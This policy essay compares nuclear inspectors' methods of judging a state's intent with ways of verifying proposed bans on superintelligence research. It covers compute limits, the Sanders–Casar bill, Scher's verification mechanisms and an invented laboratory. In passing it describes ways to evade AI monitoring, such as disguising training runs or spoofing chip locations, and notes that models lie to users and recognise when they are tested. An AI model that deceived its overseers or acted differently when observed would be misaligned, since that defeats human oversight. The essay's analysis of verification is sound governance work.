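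The Washington Post (2003) reported that Iraq's tube orders seemed familiar to analysts because Iraq had imported aluminium tubes for centrifuges in the 1980s. Those earlier tubes had different specifications, including a much larger diameter. Someone who did not remember the 1980s imports might have taken the difference as a reason to look for another use for the new tubes.

In another invented example, an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a country has a weapons programme, then sees a sign that is twice as likely if the country is innocent as if it has a programme. The estimate should fall to 67%. But if the analyst dismisses the innocent explanation as a lie and treats the sign as three times as likely under a weapons programme, the estimate rises to 92%.

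Zlotnick describes the opposite mistake from 1962. Cuban refugees reported seeing objects that looked like medium-range missiles, but analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had trouble believing them. In both cases, the analysts' opinion of the hypothesis affected how much they trusted the source. Formal arithmetic does not prevent this, because a person still chooses the ratio.

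By August 2001 the tubes were known to match those used in a rocket, which should have pushed their ratio well below 1. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) recounts that a year later Vice President Dick Cheney was calling them "irrefutable evidence" of a nuclear programme. *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) traces the same change in official assessments of Iraq's weapons in general, in which concern was fairly low from 1998 to 2001 and then rose steeply in 2002.

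The change may have been partly in how much risk the US government would accept. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes the United States as determined to avoid another 11 September and demanding incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed. A government may decide to act on a 10% chance if it thinks the danger is great enough, but it should then say that the chance is 10%.

### How many capable countries sought a bomb?

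Zlotnick wrote that practical intelligence officers long for evidence whose weight they can document with something like actuarial statistics. Political scientists have tried to provide such statistics for the starting odds. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 went on to acquire nuclear weapons (*Almost nuclear*, 2015).

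More countries sought nuclear weapons than got them. The dataset's test of capacity is whether a country had a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, even on a laboratory scale. Of the 31 countries that did, 22 had at least one with a military purpose. That is only a rough count of those that wanted a bomb, because the dataset also labels a plant military if the armed forces helped to build or run it. It does not label a plant military merely because the country may have wanted to keep the option of a bomb open, as Japan may have.

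The base rate therefore depends on which countries are counted and which outcome is used. The table adds a wider group, the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and shows how the probability of a weapons aim changes given one sign that is three times as likely with that aim as without it.

| Group and outcome | Base rate | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a research reactor that acquired nuclear weapons | 10 of 69, or 14% | 34% |
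| Countries with enrichment or reprocessing that acquired nuclear weapons | 10 of 31, or 32% | 59% |
| Countries with enrichment or reprocessing that had a military plant | 22 of 31, or 71% | 88% |

None of these figures is the right starting point for an inspector today. They cover more than seventy years, so the chance that a country has an active programme in any given year is much lower. They also include countries such as the United States that built their first enrichment plants to make bombs, and a country that opens a plant under inspection is in a different position.

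A nuclear power industry may make a weapons programme less attractive. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that although such an industry gives a country more technical ability, it also makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be discovered and sanctions more costly.

Of the 31 countries in the dataset, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and all of those "arguably" had dedicated weapons programmes. If so, a hidden enrichment plant is a far better sign of weapons work than a hidden shipment of tubes. The word "arguably" matters because historians may have classed some programmes as military partly because they were secret. South Korea's laser experiments suggest that not every hidden laboratory is part of a bomb project.

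### More than two explanations

The arithmetic so far has compared a weapons programme with everything else. Zlotnick calls "everything else" a catch-all hypothesis and shows how it can mislead. Troops moving towards a border look like strong evidence of an invasion if the alternative is peace. But if the alternative is that a large country is trying to frighten a small one, the movement is almost as likely without an invasion as with one, and the ratio falls to about 1.

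Many nuclear signs don't distinguish a weapons plan from hedging or bargaining. A large stock of enriched uranium is much more likely under a weapons plan than under a modest civilian programme, but a state that wanted only the option of a bomb, or bargaining power, would also build up such a stock. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that countries often stop short of a bomb because the ability to make one lets them demand concessions. He cites Japan, which used the possibility of a Japanese bomb in the 1960s to press for the return of Okinawa, and Libya, which gave up its enrichment equipment in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions.

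Volpe's theory may also help distinguish bargaining from preparation. He thinks a state has the most leverage when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing, and that each later advance makes its promise to stop harder to believe. If he is right, a government that wanted only a bargaining chip would gain less and less by adding to its stockpile, so continued growth suggests that it wants something more. This counts somewhat against a pure bargaining explanation for Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, but the theory relies on detailed studies of just three countries, and Iran may have misjudged its leverage.

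The two highest-ranked signs are better at separating hedging from a decision to build. A state that wants leverage needs other countries to notice its uranium, but it gains nothing from weapon calculations that nobody knows about. Even these signs are not conclusive, since Sweden did both kinds of work while its government kept postponing the decision.

### Published models

Several research groups have built Bayesian networks of proliferation, which link factors such as wealth, rivalry and nuclear technology by conditional probabilities. Entering facts about a country changes the estimated chance that it will seek a weapon.

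In *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity* (2011), Coles, Dalton and colleagues at an American national laboratory used a network to test whether political factors improved on technical ones. The network rated each country's propensity to seek weapons in each year on five levels, from very low to very high. They compared the ratings with two political scientists' historical classification of countries as not interested in weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them.

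The full model came closer to that history than the technical factors alone 59% of the time. Its average distance from the history was 0.73, against 0.83 for technical factors and 0.86 for political ones, where zero is a perfect match. Combining the factors helped a little, but 0.73 is still a poor score. A model that gave every level a 20% chance would score about 0.88 for a country with no interest in weapons. A model that always predicted "very low" would score almost perfectly for such countries, which are the great majority in any year, but it would miss every weapons programme. The average distance is therefore a bad measure of whether a model can detect weapons programmes.

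Coles and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experts set many of the probabilities, that the history used as "truth" is itself a judgement, and that the results changed with how its categories were converted into numbers. In a trial of an earlier version on six African countries, South Africa, which had by then given up its nuclear weapons, came out highest, with a 42% chance of being in the top category.

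Other groups had even less to test against. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* checked whether a model helped non-experts reach the conclusions that experts had reached. *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions*, a thesis, checked a few simple scenarios against intuition. A model that passes such tests may still reproduce the experts' mistakes, and experts can agree and be wrong, as most of the American agencies were about Iraq in 2002.

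Prediction is a harder test. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, used statistical learning to look for the conditions under which a capable country starts a weapons programme, and judged theories by how well they predicted cases left out of the training data. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agrees with an earlier finding that most quantitative studies fail that test. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says this is because there are few cases and governments keep their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result. Crevar (2024), in *A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, says that the model "will not predict if a country will build or use a nuclear bomb".

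Models of this kind might help an analyst choose the 10% in the invented example, but they help much less with the likelihood ratios. The network that Coles and colleagues built does not include evidence such as a detonator, an implausible excuse or a letter between two projects.

### Should inspectors judge intent at all?

In a 2009 article on "nuclear mind reading", James Acton argues against judging nuclear activities by a state's intentions. He argues that the IAEA does not assess intentions and cannot, and that emphasising them leads to unresolvable disputes about ambiguous activities. While governments argue about motive, they fail to act on a clear breach, and the rules lose their force.

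Acton's alternative is to enforce rules on conduct. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, Acton (2009) proposed that NPT members agree in advance to treat the most serious deliberate breaches of safeguards as violations of Article II, the ban on making nuclear weapons. A state that hid a large enrichment plant would then be presumed, without proof, to want a bomb. Acton also wanted the response to be the same for every country. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2009) on the proposal, he noted that the United States had said little in public about South Korea's violations while drawing attention to those of Iran and North Korea.

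The cases give him considerable support. The IAEA's Board could find Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare a reactor, whatever the reactor was for. South Korea's failure to report its uranium was a breach even if its scientists were only curious. UN resolutions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose without supervision, so other governments could lawfully stop the shipment without deciding whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The claim that they were for centrifuges turned a smuggling case into an argument for war.

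Acton's rule still requires some judgment about state of mind, because it applies to "deliberate" breaches. Someone must decide whether a government hid its material or merely kept bad records. Goldschmidt likewise asked in 2009 how to tell non-compliance from "minor reporting oversights". Still, showing that officials knew they were breaking a reporting rule is easier than showing that they wanted a bomb.

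Safeguards apply to nuclear material, as Ford shows by quoting Iran's agreement. A team that models a nuclear explosion on a computer, or fires a hemispherical charge around a tungsten core, may use no nuclear material and break no accounting rule. Such work can still be unlawful because of its purpose, under the American reading of Article II that William Foster gave in 1968. If inspectors enforced only the rules on material, a state could do much of the work on a weapon without breaking them and produce the uranium last.

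Acton found a precedent for his view in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan's advantage, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), was that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The plan would have forbidden countries and companies to mine uranium or build the main types of reactor, whatever their purpose, and left dangerous activities to an international authority. The NPT lets countries mine, enrich and reprocess, so most operations remain legal and inspectors cannot rely on the same rule.

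Acton could reply that governments should write more rules on conduct, as they did in Section T of the 2015 deal with Iran, which banned modelling nuclear explosive devices and restricted certain equipment. Such rules are better than asking about motive when negotiators can list the activity in advance. But no list will cover everything, and negotiators could not ban all work on explosives or neutrons without also banning ordinary industry and defence research. Acton's later advice on Iran also narrows the disagreement, because he wanted the IAEA to investigate weapons-related work thoroughly and report *what* a state had done. A report that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device would satisfy him and leave little doubt about the purpose.

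Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the supposedly objective limits governments use to decide how to respond rest on unstated beliefs about intent. American officials spent decades arguing over counts of Soviet missiles and loopholes in treaties. The counts mattered much less once Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspections and cuts, even though the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed much. Lebovic sees the same habit in the debate about Iran, where people argued over technical limits when they really disagreed about what Iran wanted.

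Lebovic's point is about choosing limits and responses, while Acton's strongest argument is about finding that a state has broken a rule. Inspectors can report an undeclared reactor without saying what its owner wanted, and governments can then argue about how dangerous the owner is. This doesn't work for weapons research that uses no nuclear material, appears on no list and has a plausible civilian or military use, because there is no breach to report until somebody has judged the purpose of the research.

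## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the research they would restrict

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of signers in the tens of thousands. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose call the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted in a draft bill on data centres in March 2026.

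The signers did not say which work counts as "development". The word "manufacture" caused a similar problem in the NPT, but "development" is harder to define because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. A ban has to apply to earlier steps, most of which also lead to ordinary AI products. Legislators could define the forbidden steps by how much computation they use, what the resulting system can do, where the research is leading or what the researchers want. Two detailed proposals try to avoid asking what researchers want, but neither can do so completely.

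### Limits on computation

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops AI from becoming more capable until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. They think this could take decades.

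The main limits apply to training, in which a developer adjusts a model by running huge numbers of calculations on data. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models.

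The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40%. The largest cluster that an owner could keep unmonitored would therefore manage about:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

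At that speed, an owner would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 in about five years.

These limits apply to conduct, regardless of its purpose. An inspector who finds 40 of these chips in an unregistered warehouse has found a violation, whether the owner was using them to develop superintelligence or to forecast the weather. The rules on undeclared nuclear material work the same way.

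### Restricted research

The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The agreement would ban some research and allow other research, classed as controlled, to continue under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would cover only research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement.

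*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives examples of research that a ban on superintelligence might restrict. The main target would be work on frontier models and general-purpose capabilities, and the design of better AI chips might be another. Governments might also ban research into decentralised training, which makes a training run harder to find by spreading it over many sites.

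Read literally, "advances towards superintelligence" describes where research leads, not what the researcher wants. If a hospital team looking for a cheap way to train a model to read scans invents a training method that also improves general-purpose models, its work could fall under the ban even though the team had no interest in superintelligence. The ban might not cover someone who tries to build a superintelligence by a hopeless method, because that work may not advance anything.

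But inspectors would often have to decide before anyone knew the results, and Scher acknowledges that predicting the downstream effects of research is "inherently difficult". The researchers' plans would then be some of the best evidence of where the work was going, even though their aim was not part of the rule.

Governments might also make intent part of the offence. According to Scher, the agreement requires only that each party "prohibits and prevents" restricted research, and leaves the details of enforcement open. Each country would presumably write its own criminal law, and some might require proof of intent while others did not.

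### Research on eight chips

Some important AI research does not need a large data centre, which would make limits on computation harder to enforce. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, studied how much computation researchers had used to develop the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations in total.

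Eight chips are half of what the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored, and 10^21 operations are a tenth of the amount at which it would start monitoring training. Inspectors who knew about every large data centre in the world could still miss about half of such work. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

Restricted research would be somewhat easier to detect than that figure suggests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. To learn whether an idea would improve a frontier model, researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. But nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation holds back frontier research, so it is hard to say how much protection this offers.

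### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim. Cappelletti (2026) points out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the American bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. If passed, it would turn the demand for a prohibition into criminal law.

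*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system qualifies if it outperforms people in most fields or at most cognitive tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions concern what the system can do, regardless of what its developer intended. They still leave room for dispute, since whether a system meets the first depends on which tasks an examiner chooses and which people the system has to outperform.

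*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had a broader definition. It included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could "easily" modify to do so. The second part would have covered a developer who stopped just short of building a prohibited system, much as a hedging state stops just short of building a bomb.

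Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the draft agreement's upper limit. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI. Officials could compare those plans with what the companies built. The approval rule in the 2015 Iran deal would have allowed monitors to make the same kind of comparison for explosives research.

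### The precursor traits

The bill also forbids systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
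- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that this would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The deception trait may well cover current systems too, since Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models tended to lie to their users.

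*Reason* is right about the breadth of the list. It is less convincing when it objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, because a ban meant to prevent human extinction has to take effect before the harm. The breadth is still awkward for the sponsors, because Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill mentions the term once and does not define it. A definition would require a judgement of degree, because it would have to draw a line between a programmer who uses an AI assistant and a laboratory in which AI does nearly all the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice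 as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Even with a measurement like that, people could disagree about whether AI had "greatly" accelerated the work.

### Does any offence depend on intent?

The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Prosecutors could therefore rely on test results and internal messages showing that managers knew a model might have a forbidden trait, without having to show that the company wanted that trait or a superintelligence.

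Intent would matter more if the project failed. In their summary, Sanders and Casar proposed penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a company trained a model to automate AI research and the model proved useless at it, the company would not have built a forbidden system, so a prosecutor would have to show that it had tried to. American courts ordinarily require proof of intent for an attempt.

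The table sets out what investigators would have to establish under the main rules in both proposals.

| Rule | What investigators must establish | Does aim matter? |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 operations (draft agreement) | The amount of computation | No |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (draft agreement) | The number and location of the chips | No |
| No banned research (draft agreement) | Where the research is likely to lead | As evidence |
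| No superintelligence or precursor traits (bill) | What the system can do and, for criminal penalties, at least recklessness | No, but awareness of the risk does |
| No attempts to violate or circumvent the bans (sponsors' summary) | What the accused was trying to do | Yes |

### Twenty-eight ways to check

In a 2026 paper, Scher examines how governments could check that nobody was doing banned research. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting on their own. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, a few of which would prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher groups the mechanisms by target, but they also differ in how much they could reveal about the purpose of the research.

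| Target | Number | Examples | What they could reveal about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Orders, plans and first-hand accounts |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of computer code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Stated plans, which inspectors can compare with the work |
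| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of requests to AI models | Mainly what the chips were doing |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Keeping algorithms, and AI able to do AI research, out of other hands | Very little |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. One model for rewarding informants is the SEC, the American financial regulator, which offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Cappelletti reported that some AI company employees have already publicly backed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

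A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. The draft agreement lists challenge inspections, which a government can demand at short notice, as one way to find hidden chips. For research, Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a search might find plans as well as equipment. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand an inspection of any facility, and the host country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

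Declared organisations would have to register their controlled research in advance. Scher points out that a violation could then happen only if the authorities had wrongly approved the plan or the researchers had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant breach. Inspectors could punish the evasion without proving what the research was for. Registration would be less effective against a plan that was accurate but incomplete.

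Automated code review would also avoid the question of motive. In Scher's example, the reviewing AI reports that a piece of code contains a novel training algorithm and therefore counts as restricted research. Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply, but it would cover the hospital team's work too.

Inspectors could use a similar check against small covert groups. A group that developed a new training method on a few hidden chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under monitoring. Inspectors could review the training code there for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would not help if the group had its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

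Automation makes that problem worse. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills that matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs computation but hardly any human experts, so fewer people might reveal it. Governments could at least monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people.

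Scher also guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. It may be reasonable for law-abiding companies and their investors, but it is little help in estimating how much research a government would do if it had decided to cheat.

The paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. Governments can therefore use its catalogue of mechanisms with different treaties, but the mechanisms are hard to rate. If a treaty banned all new training, monitors would only have to tell training from the ordinary use of finished models. If it banned improvements to general-purpose AI but allowed safety research and medical models, they would have to interpret individual experiments, some of which would serve both banned and permitted purposes.

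### When the aim is no longer public

Scher and colleagues note that many AI developers say openly that they aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. For now, then, investigators would seldom have to guess what the leading companies intend. Hidden intent would become a problem only once a ban gave companies a reason to stop stating that aim. A company could then describe much the same research as work on medical software or office assistants.

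A company's old statements would still be on record, but they would be evidence of what it wanted before the ban. The word "superintelligence" may also become poor evidence of a company's aims. In September 2026, President Trump said he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, Roll Call reported. A company that announces a "superintelligence" project in the United States may now mean only a better chatbot.

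## Which nuclear methods carry over to AI research

If a ban made companies stop talking about superintelligence, inspectors would have to infer a laboratory's aim from what it does, as nuclear inspectors did with Iran and Iraq. No such ban is in force, so nobody has tried this. The judgements below about which signs would work are inferences from the nuclear cases, except where they are credited to a named source.

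### How good is the nuclear comparison?

People who want to limit AI often take nuclear inspection as a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs and cite the NPT and the IAEA as evidence that treaties and inspectors can govern a dangerous technology. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write about weapons systems rather than superintelligence. They make the nuclear comparison because they think that the dangers are similar in scale, that nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Researchers' familiarity with those ideas makes the comparison easy to explain, but it isn't evidence that the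 methods would work.

Fujimoto and Benz also raise the best objection, that nuclear inspectors can measure things. Their example is two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, and any trained expert could check the reading against an agreed standard. No instrument does this for an AI system, and methods for working out what a neural network has learned are too immature to convince all the experts. Fujimoto and Benz add three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: companies lead AI development, AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

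The lack of measurements matters less for judging purpose than for checking compliance. In the nuclear cases, instruments showed what was there, but most of the evidence about its purpose came from letters, organisation charts and governments' explanations. AI laboratories produce plenty of similar material, but inspectors would lack an independent check on the documents, like the uranium particles that supported Iran's seized archive.

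Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Her argument is about safety, but it also applies to part of a ban. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory has more than 16 unmonitored chips, but it would be much harder to confirm or refute a claim that its research "advances towards superintelligence".

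### Research with no permitted use

The best sign of nuclear weapons intent was research that only a weapons maker would need, such as modelling the explosion of a bomb core. AI research seems to have no equivalent, because a superintelligence might be a more capable version of a product that companies already sell, whereas a bomb is a different object from a reactor.

Automating AI research is an obvious sign to look for, because many people expect it to lead to superintelligence. But a system that can do AI research can also write ordinary software, which customers pay for. Scher suggests that an agreement could try to prevent such systems, for instance by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. The ability itself would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to infer a developer's aim from it.

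Research on evading inspectors comes closer. A laboratory might look for ways to disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model, or to make chips report a false location. Hardly any product needs this research, but people who build monitoring equipment do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for teams to attack proposed devices before governments rely on them. Evasion research at a laboratory without such an assignment would therefore be a strong sign of cheating, but it would not show whether the laboratory was hiding a superintelligence project or, for example, a medical model trained without permission.

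### Chips, cables and staff

Buying AI chips is weak evidence of purpose, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A laboratory with far more chips than its customers need would be more suspicious, just as a country is when it enriches more uranium than its reactors can use. But a surplus of chips can also result from a company overestimating demand.

The connections between chips could be more informative than the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the much larger amount of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. If a laboratory had permission only to serve existing models,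 an order for fast links between groups would be harder to explain than an order for more chips.

Hiring is a weak sign of a superintelligence aim because serving a model and training one require many of the same engineers. A company that only serves models would attract attention if it recruited specialists in training. If it merely kept the specialists it already had, its intent would be as hard to infer as Iran's was when the country kept its weapons scientists together.

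### Links between teams

Looking for links between teams or projects is probably the nuclear method that carries over best. Suppose one team in a laboratory is looking for training methods that need less compute, another is collecting text, and a third allocates chips. Each has an ordinary reason for its work. But if the first team asks the third to reserve enough chips for a model that the laboratory is not allowed to train, few innocent explanations remain. The letter from Iran's uranium project to its missile project mattered for the same reason.

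Contact between teams would, on its own, be weaker evidence of intent at an AI company than it was in Iran. Teams at an AI company share code and talk to each other routinely, whereas staff on a uranium project have little reason to write to missile engineers. Inspectors would have to look at what one team gave another and what the second team did with it. They would learn less from this at a small company, where the same five people might do everything.

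### Explanations and experiment logs

Inspectors could check an AI laboratory's explanation against dated records, as nuclear inspectors did for Iraq's aluminium tubes and Iran's detonators. If managers say some experiments were meant to reduce running costs, the records should include complaints about those costs from before the experiments, an approved budget, and measurements of the savings.

AI researchers leave better records than most weapons scientists did. Software can log when each experiment started, its settings and its results. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep records of meetings, code changes and the jobs their chips ran, and hand over a selection on request. Inspectors could compare these records with the products an organisation has released, which it cannot secretly change. A signed ledger of the organisation's code would also make later changes to the code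 easier to detect.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss "compute accounting", the closest AI equivalent to weighing uranium. A data centre's operator lists all the work its chips have done, inspectors repeat some of it to check the list, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip time would not be enough for a forbidden training run.

An invented example shows what this would miss. A data centre with 1,000 H100 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its records account for 690,000, leaving about 4% unexplained. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the gap amounts to:

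30,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 4.3 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a twentieth of the 10^24 operations that the draft agreement would prohibit in a single run. But it would be enough for about forty research projects of 10^21 operations each, the scale that sufficed for about half the innovations Barnett studied. So accounting can rule out a large training run and still leave enough compute for a lot of research.

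Outsiders have already compared one company's public account of its research with its private records. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

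The private version would have given readers a different impression from the public statement, although the public statement was not false. Even the private records left room for disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure about it.

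### Secrecy, deletion and unexplained ability

Secrecy was a poor sign of weapons work, and it would be an even worse sign of a superintelligence aim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computation and training as commercially sensitive. Any competitor would say the same, so it is normal for a laboratory to hide its methods from the public.

An AI company's refusal to show its methods to inspectors who must keep them confidential would be more suspicious than keeping them secret from rivals. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when somebody refuses to cooperate, which they say nuclear non-proliferation practice allows. This presumption would be fair only if companies could trust inspectors not to pass their methods to rivals.

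Deleted files need to be interpreted with similar care. Companies regularly delete data to save money or protect customers' privacy. But if a laboratory erased its experiment logs a week after inspectors asked for them, the deletion would look much more like Iran's building work at Parchin.

Tests of finished models may be a partial counterpart to the swabs that helped to expose Iraq's secret enrichment. If a company's model became much more capable than its declared training could explain, secret research might be the reason. Scher proposes testing for such gains but warns that researchers cannot predict ability from training very well, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore be a reason to investigate. Even if confirmed, it would show only that secret research had happened, not its purpose.

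### An invented laboratory

Suppose a ban allows a company to serve the models it already had and make them cheaper to run, but forbids it to develop more capable ones. Inspectors learn that the company has used 12 H100 chips for training-efficiency experiments, which look for ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations.

Twelve chips are fewer than the 16 the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 10^21 operations in about two and a half days. The results could still be important, because the agreement limits the number of operations but not what a developer gets from them. A method four times as efficient would bring a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the agreement's upper limit.

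There are at least five possible purposes:

- *Cheaper service*: the company wants smaller versions of its existing models.
- *Special product*: it wants to adapt a model for hospitals or another group of customers.
- *Threat estimate*: a government has asked how far a hidden project could get with a few chips, much as Swedish defence scientists studied what weapons an enemy might have.
- *Open option*: the company wants better methods ready in case the ban ends.
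- *Secret project*: it is already preparing to train a forbidden model.

The table follows the form of the IAEA's chart of possible Iranian missile payloads. The table's ratings are illustrative guesses, and real inspectors would need engineers to supply better ones.

| What inspectors find | Cheaper service | Special product | Threat estimate | Open option | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
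| Experiments train new models from scratch | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Researchers test each method at several sizes and forecast results for much larger models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Tests measure general reasoning, not customers' tasks | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Nobody measured the cost of serving users | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely |
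| There is no outside client and no registered plan | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| The team asks for thousands of chips to use the new method | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

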